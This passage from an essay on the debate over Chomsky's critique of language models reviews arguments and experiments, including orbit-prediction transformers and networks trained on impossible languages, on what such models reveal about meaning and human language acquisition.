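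The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment listens in on messages sent through an undersea cable. Even with flawless grammar, it couldn't help someone who asked how to fend off a bear, whether it was born with that grammar or learned it from the cable. Bender therefore considers innateness irrelevant. She thinks meaning requires a connection between words and things, which neither statistics nor an inborn grammar provides.

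The octopus story is a less decisive objection to Sutskever than it looks. When the octopus fails to help, it also fails to predict what the man it is impersonating would have said about bears. So Bender and Sutskever could agree that good prediction in such a case takes knowledge of bears. They disagree about whether text can supply that knowledge. The octopus had only the islanders' messages to learn from, whereas a language model is trained on a lot of text about bears, sticks and what people do with them.

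Christopher Manning, whom Aaronson quoted reacting with hostility to the op-ed, had argued to Weil in late February that a system can learn meaning from text. He favours the theory that a word's meaning is a description of the contexts in which it appears, and he called the requirement that words be linked to real objects a narrow, twentieth-century position. If he is right, a system that learns the contexts has learned at least part of the meaning. He admitted that "this isn't a very formal argument", and when Weil asked how he defines meaning, he said he finds that difficult.

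### Orbits without gravity

Dietterich's question about how to test for causal models has since had a direct answer, in the op-ed's own subject of moving bodies.

It helps to see first how fitting predictions could lead to a law. Piantadosi imagines a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance, *r*, or with the square of distance. The physicist writes one equation that covers both possibilities:

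*F* = α · (1/*r*) + (1 − α) · (1/*r*²)

Suppose a formula for gravity uses a number, α, to weight two theories. If the measurements fit best when α is close to 1, gravity weakens in proportion to distance; if they fit best when α is close to 0, it weakens with the square of the distance, as Newton said. Adjusting α to improve predictions therefore selects a theory. Piantadosi argues that training a neural network does the same over an enormous range of possible theories, though the selected theory is represented by billions of numbers that are hard to interpret.

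The example shows that fitting can find a law, but his physicist measured forces and wrote the right law into the equation as one of two options. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested what happens without that help. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, to predict the paths of planets very accurately. To see whether it had absorbed Newton's mechanics, they gave it a small amount of data on a related task, predicting the force on a planet, and examined its predictions for the rest. A network that had learned Newton's law should tend to predict Newton's forces when the data leave the answer open.

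It did not. The researchers then used symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the network's force predictions followed, and the result was nonsense. The network was about the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and was trained on up to 20 billion tokens, so a lack of data doesn't obviously explain the failure.

This is the best evidence for the op-ed's distinction between prediction and explanation. It refutes the general claim that predicting something well requires understanding what causes it. The distinction also matters in practice, since Vafa and colleagues found that models that leaned more strongly towards the true mechanics of a domain did better when retrained for new tasks that depend on those mechanics.

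But a network can predict orbits from their shapes, as Kepler did, and nothing in this one's training rewarded it for going further. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) revisits the experiment and tries to explain why the transformer missed the force by looking at its inductive biases, the tendencies to favour some patterns over others that come from its design and training. If that explanation is right, a network with different biases might find the law while still being trained to predict. ChatGPT also differs from a network that sees only orbits, because its training text includes physics books that state Newton's law.

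### Improbable insights

The op-ed's test of true intelligence was the ability "to think and express improbable but insightful things". Sutskever thought prediction might produce this ability. He told Patel that a good enough network could learn from the writing of ordinary people and extrapolate to what a person wiser than anyone alive would say. He thought there was a pretty good chance of this, but gave no example of a network doing it.

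Mitchell and Krakauer write that DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, seem to have an "alien" form of intuition. They suggest that such abilities might count as a new, nonhuman kind of understanding. A winning chess move that no expert expected is improbable and insightful in the ordinary sense of both words, even if the program that found it can't explain why it works. The op-ed treats insight and explanation as a single ability, but AlphaZero is a reason to think that a system can have insight without being able to explain it.

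AlphaZero does little to support Sutskever's argument, though, because it learned by playing against itself and being rewarded for winning, rather than by predicting what a person would write.

Chatbots raise a similar difficulty, since ChatGPT also went through reinforcement learning after it was trained to predict text. Developers now also reward language models for correct solutions, which is different from training them to predict the next word of text someone else wrote. When such a system produces something insightful, nobody can tell from the result alone how much of it is due to next-word prediction. The orbit experiment is less ambiguous in this respect because its transformer learned about the planets' paths by predicting them.

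## The defence that language models explain nothing about human language

Marcus defended the op-ed's conclusions more than how it argued for them. He agreed with Chomsky that language models are useful technology, but far from true artificial intelligence and even further from revealing anything useful about the human mind. But he thought the essay was overwritten, with needlessly inflammatory words like "lumbering". He also conceded that it used anecdotes carelessly, engaged little with the empirical literature and said little that was new.

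Marcus still scored the replies by Bender, Aaronson and the machine learning researchers as "Chomsky 4, Challengers 0". He had been arguing with some of them himself. Even if their replies were bad, the op-ed could still be wrong. The missing literature is also a bigger concession than Marcus treats it as, because what language models can reveal about the mind is partly an empirical question.

Moments after Marcus published his post, Chomsky emailed him a better argument than any it contained, and Marcus added part of that argument as an update.

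### Chomsky's argument

Chomsky compared language models to a theory in physics that covers possible and impossible events alike and cannot tell them apart. His argument has two premises:

1. A theory that fits possible and impossible cases alike explains nothing.
2. Language models learn impossible languages as well as real ones.
3. **So** language models reveal nothing about language or how people acquire it.

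He called the flaw irremediable. If the models get better at real languages, he wrote, they will also get better at impossible ones, so their progress "only reveals more clearly" what is wrong with them. On this view, no chatbot's fluency could count against him. But researchers can test whether networks do learn impossible languages as well as real ones.

In *ChatGPT and human intelligence* (April 2023), Mirfakhraie asked Chomsky about two critics, Piantadosi and the linguist Daniel Everett, who had argued that language models refute his views on inborn grammar. Chomsky replied that the models' minor flaw is that they need "astronomical amounts of data", while children master the basics of a language from sparse evidence. He said their major flaw is that they do just as well with impossible languages, which humans cannot acquire "in the manner of children (if at all)". He also said that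 Piantadosi showed no awareness of these problems. That is unfair, since Piantadosi's paper discusses both the amount of data and the complaint that the models are too unconstrained.

Some of Chomsky's allies put the amount of data first. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023), a reply to Piantadosi, opens with the point that children need several orders of magnitude less language than the models do. Chomsky's lower ranking of this objection makes sense if he wanted a flaw that engineers could never fix, because someone might one day train a good model on as little language as a child hears.

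### Piantadosi's case and Katzir's answer

Piantadosi argues that the success of language models is a failure for generative linguistics, the tradition Chomsky founded, which describes a language by explicit rules that generate its sentences. Linguists in this tradition have proposed many inborn principles, such as limits on which noun a pronoun can refer to. Language models write grammatical text even though nobody built any of these principles into them. Piantadosi concludes that a learner can discover the hierarchical structure of sentences without having it built in, and that predicting words is enough to learn most of grammar.

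Chomsky had earlier told Marcus that the models were like a theory of physics consisting only of "Anything goes." Piantadosi replies that learners that are equally powerful in principle perform very differently in practice. For example, a simple three-layer network can approximate any computable function but is bad at predicting text. Comparing such networks shows which assumptions about learning work. This is a good answer to the charge that the models explain nothing, although a design that predicts text well may still learn very differently from a child.

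Roni Katzir, a generative linguist at Tel Aviv University, had replied to Piantadosi by 17 March 2023. In *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition* (2023), he objected to treating language models as theories of the human mind, and especially as better theories than generative linguists had produced. He did not object to studying the models with the tools of cognitive science, which he said others had done fruitfully.

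*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) summarises two reasons that Katzir and Danny Fox later gave. Language models do not separate what a speaker knows from how well the speaker performs at a given moment, or what is correct from what is likely. Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but very unlikely. A language model gives it a low probability, and this alone doesn't show whether the problem is the grammar or the meaning.

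Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested something close to this on eight models. They took 50 ordinary sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending to "water cold", "cold tears" or "cold laptops". All eight models gave endings like "cold laptops" a lower probability than endings like "water cold", which should have been the least likely if probability tracked grammar. Seven of the eight showed no significant difference between endings like "water cold" and those like "cold tears", which are grammatical but odd.

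This supports Katzir and Fox, but it provides little evidence about impossible languages in Chomsky's sense. "Water cold" breaks a rule of English, but Spanish normally puts the noun before the adjective. Leivada and colleagues also concluded that the op-ed's claim needed reconsidering, because the models consistently gave lower probabilities to flawed sentences. Leivada also worked with Marcus on the study that found gaps in o3-mini-high's grasp of syntax, and so is hardly a partisan of language models.

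### Training networks on impossible languages

The op-ed supported its claim about impossible languages with one experiment, which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers published in 2020. They trained recurrent networks, an older design than ChatGPT's, and the networks learned to match verbs to their subjects even in partly reversed sentences.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, ran a much broader test. They made impossible languages by altering English text in three ways:

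- **Shuffling.** They reordered the words of each sentence, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as one scrambled order for every sentence of a given length.
- **Reversing.** They turned all or part of each sentence backwards.
- **Counting.** They removed the verb's ending and put a marker four words later, so that "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf s".

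The counting languages are the most interesting, because linguists know of no human language with such a rule. For each language, Kallini and colleagues trained the small version of GPT-2 from scratch five times on text from BabyLM, a collection meant to be closer in size to what a child hears.

They measured learning by how well each network predicted new sentences in its own language. The surprisal of a word *w* is

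*S*(*w*) = −log₂ *p*(*w* | the words before it)

so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal. A perplexity of 23 means that the network was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 23 equally likely words, and lower is better.

Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity and random shuffles had the highest. Reversed English came much closer to ordinary English than the shuffles did, and the differences for the counting languages were "quite minimal". Kallini and colleagues found a clearer gap when they looked only at the verb markers. The network predicted a marker better right after the verb than four words later, although it learned the counting rule too.

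Tim Hunter, a linguist at UCLA, objected that this was the wrong comparison. His example of a normal grammatical rule turns "The dog that will chase the cat will bark" into "Will the dog that will chase the cat bark?" The "will" that moves is the eighth word of that sentence but the third of "The dog will bark", so a speaker cannot find it by counting. The speaker has to treat "the dog that will chase the cat" as a single phrase, which linguists call a constituent. Chomsky claims that humans readily learn rules that link distant words through constituents, but not rules that link them by counting.

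Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, points out that the natural language in the experiment put the marker right next to the verb, so the counting rule may have been harder simply because its marker was further away. He proposed comparing two languages that both separate the marker from the verb. One would put it after the verb's object, as in "He clean the bookshelf s with glee", and the other four words after the verb, as in "He clean the bookshelf with glee s". He did not run the test or predict its result. Kallini and Potts (December 2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, cited his proposal as a question for future work.

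Hunter's objection does not apply to the shuffled languages, but Bowers and Mitchell (2025) raise one that does in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*. A random shuffle leaves no word order to learn. A fixed shuffle that changes with sentence length creates a different random language for each length, which any learner would find hard. They argue that the network's success with the other impossible languages matters more. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), both co-authors of the original experiment, reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that every impossible language was harder than English. The results fit both descriptions, since some of the languages were only slightly harder. The op-ed's claim of "equal facility" and the original paper's summary that GPT-2 "struggles" with impossible languages were both too strong.

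### Other languages and larger models

The original experiment used only English. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small on 12 languages and on shuffled and reversed versions of each. The real language had the lowest perplexity in every case except Italian, where swapping neighbouring words lowered it slightly, but not significantly. The line between possible and impossible was less clear across languages. Real Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for the network than English with its words shuffled in groups of three.

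Ziv and colleagues got a more negative result. They tested nine languages with six kinds of alteration, and the real language was easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. They split text into tokens differently and used different training settings, and they admit that such choices could have changed the results.

The results for complete reversal are especially inconsistent, ranging from almost no difference to a very large one with the same network design. Ziv and colleagues found that GPT-2 predicted the real language no better than the reversed one in seven of nine cases. But *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a final loss, another measure of prediction error, of 1.81 for reversed text and 0.83 for natural text, from one training run each. The choice of text and training settings probably accounts for much of this variation,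 so any single experiment with GPT-2 should be treated as weak evidence.

All these networks were tiny by current standards. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, compared GPT-2 with much larger models, including Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on an impossible language than on its natural counterpart:

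| Impossible language | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle by sentence length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Partial reversal | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 33% | 13% | 1% |

This is roughly what Chomsky predicted in his email. The better models were also better at impossible languages, and the gap nearly closed for counting and partial reversal. But with random shuffling, the largest Llama and Qwen models had wider gaps than the smallest ones in their families, presumably because there was no rule to find.

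But the larger models had an advantage that a child would not have, because Jia and colleagues had taken models already trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text and trained them further on the altered English. An English-speaking adult who learns Pig Latin is in a similar position, and the adult's success would not show that a child could acquire Pig Latin as a first language. A fairer test of Chomsky's claim would be to train a large model on an impossible language from scratch. Perplexity is also averaged over every word, so a gap of 1 per cent could hide a larger one at the verb markers.

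### What a learner of both kinds could still show

Even if Chomsky is right that large models learn possible and impossible languages equally well, it is unclear how different that makes them from people. In *Even deeper problems with neural network models of language* (December 2023), Bever, Chomsky and colleagues wrote that humans, like neural networks, "can master both kinds of rules". They said the difference lies in brain activity, citing a 2003 experiment in which volunteers learned real and impossible rules of an unfamiliar language. The real rule activated Broca's area, a region associated with language, while the impossible rule activated only areas used for general problem-solving. Futrell and Mahowald add that the volunteers learned the impossible rules about as fast and as accurately as the real ones.

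This is much weaker than the op-ed's statement that universal grammar "limits the languages we can learn". The evidence about people is also thin. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes an early experiment in which researchers taught an invented language with impossible rules to one man, a savant with a gift for languages. Kallini and Potts note that exposing children only to an impossible language would be deeply unethical, so the crucial experiment will never happen.

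If the difference is in how people learn the rules, one result from Kallini and colleagues arguably helps Chomsky. They found that their networks used the same kind of mechanism to mark verbs whether the marker came right after the verb or four words later, whereas people seem to use different mechanisms for real and impossible rules. The comparison is rough, though, because a small network has no obvious counterpart to the brain's problem-solving areas.

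Chomsky's other premise, that a theory that fits everything explains nothing, holds for some questions about language but not others. It holds for the question of why no human language has rules that depend on counting words. If a network learns such rules as easily as any others, how it learns cannot explain why human languages lack them.

The premise fails when the question is what a learner can acquire without inborn grammar. Chomsky's claim that children need inborn help to understand the sentence about stubborn John is an example of the poverty of the stimulus argument. That argument assumes, according to *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (Hao, 2025), that a learner who relies on data can never learn anything for which the data lack crucial evidence. A network that learned such things from text would be a counterexample, even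 if it could also learn English backwards. A network with no preference for humanly possible languages would be a better counterexample, since it would show that English can be learned without such a preference.

Hao doubts that such counterexamples can settle the dispute, partly because the design of networks favours some patterns over others. Futrell and Mahowald accept that networks have such biases. They argue that the models are compatible with inborn biases, but show that these need not be strict rules or specific to language. One such bias is towards languages in which words that help to predict each other stand close together, an arrangement that shuffling destroys. This bias overlaps only partly with human limits. *Language Re-generation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the biases of language models in general.

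Some linguists still reject using language models to study human language. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) argues that human language is a computational system that works in a fundamentally different way from these models. That may be true, but a learner that works differently can still show what is learnable. Chesi (2025), a generative linguist, agrees that the models do not refute generative linguistics but thinks their success strongly supports several of its key intuitions. If Chesi is right, Chomsky is wrong that the models explain nothing about human language, even though they would then support his own tradition.

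The amount of training data matters more to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus than impossible languages do. A network is a convincing counterexample only if it gets no more help than a child, and Piantadosi concedes that current models train on at least a few thousand times as much language. He cites evidence that a model can learn most features of syntax and meaning from 10 to 100 million words. The lower end of that range is realistic, since Yang and colleagues estimate that a child hears about 10 million words over the first two to five years. But children learn those features from speech, and by the age of five they can also hold a conversation. The models' need for so much data, which Chomsky called a minor flaw, is therefore the better objection to Piantadosi, though engineers may be able to fix it.
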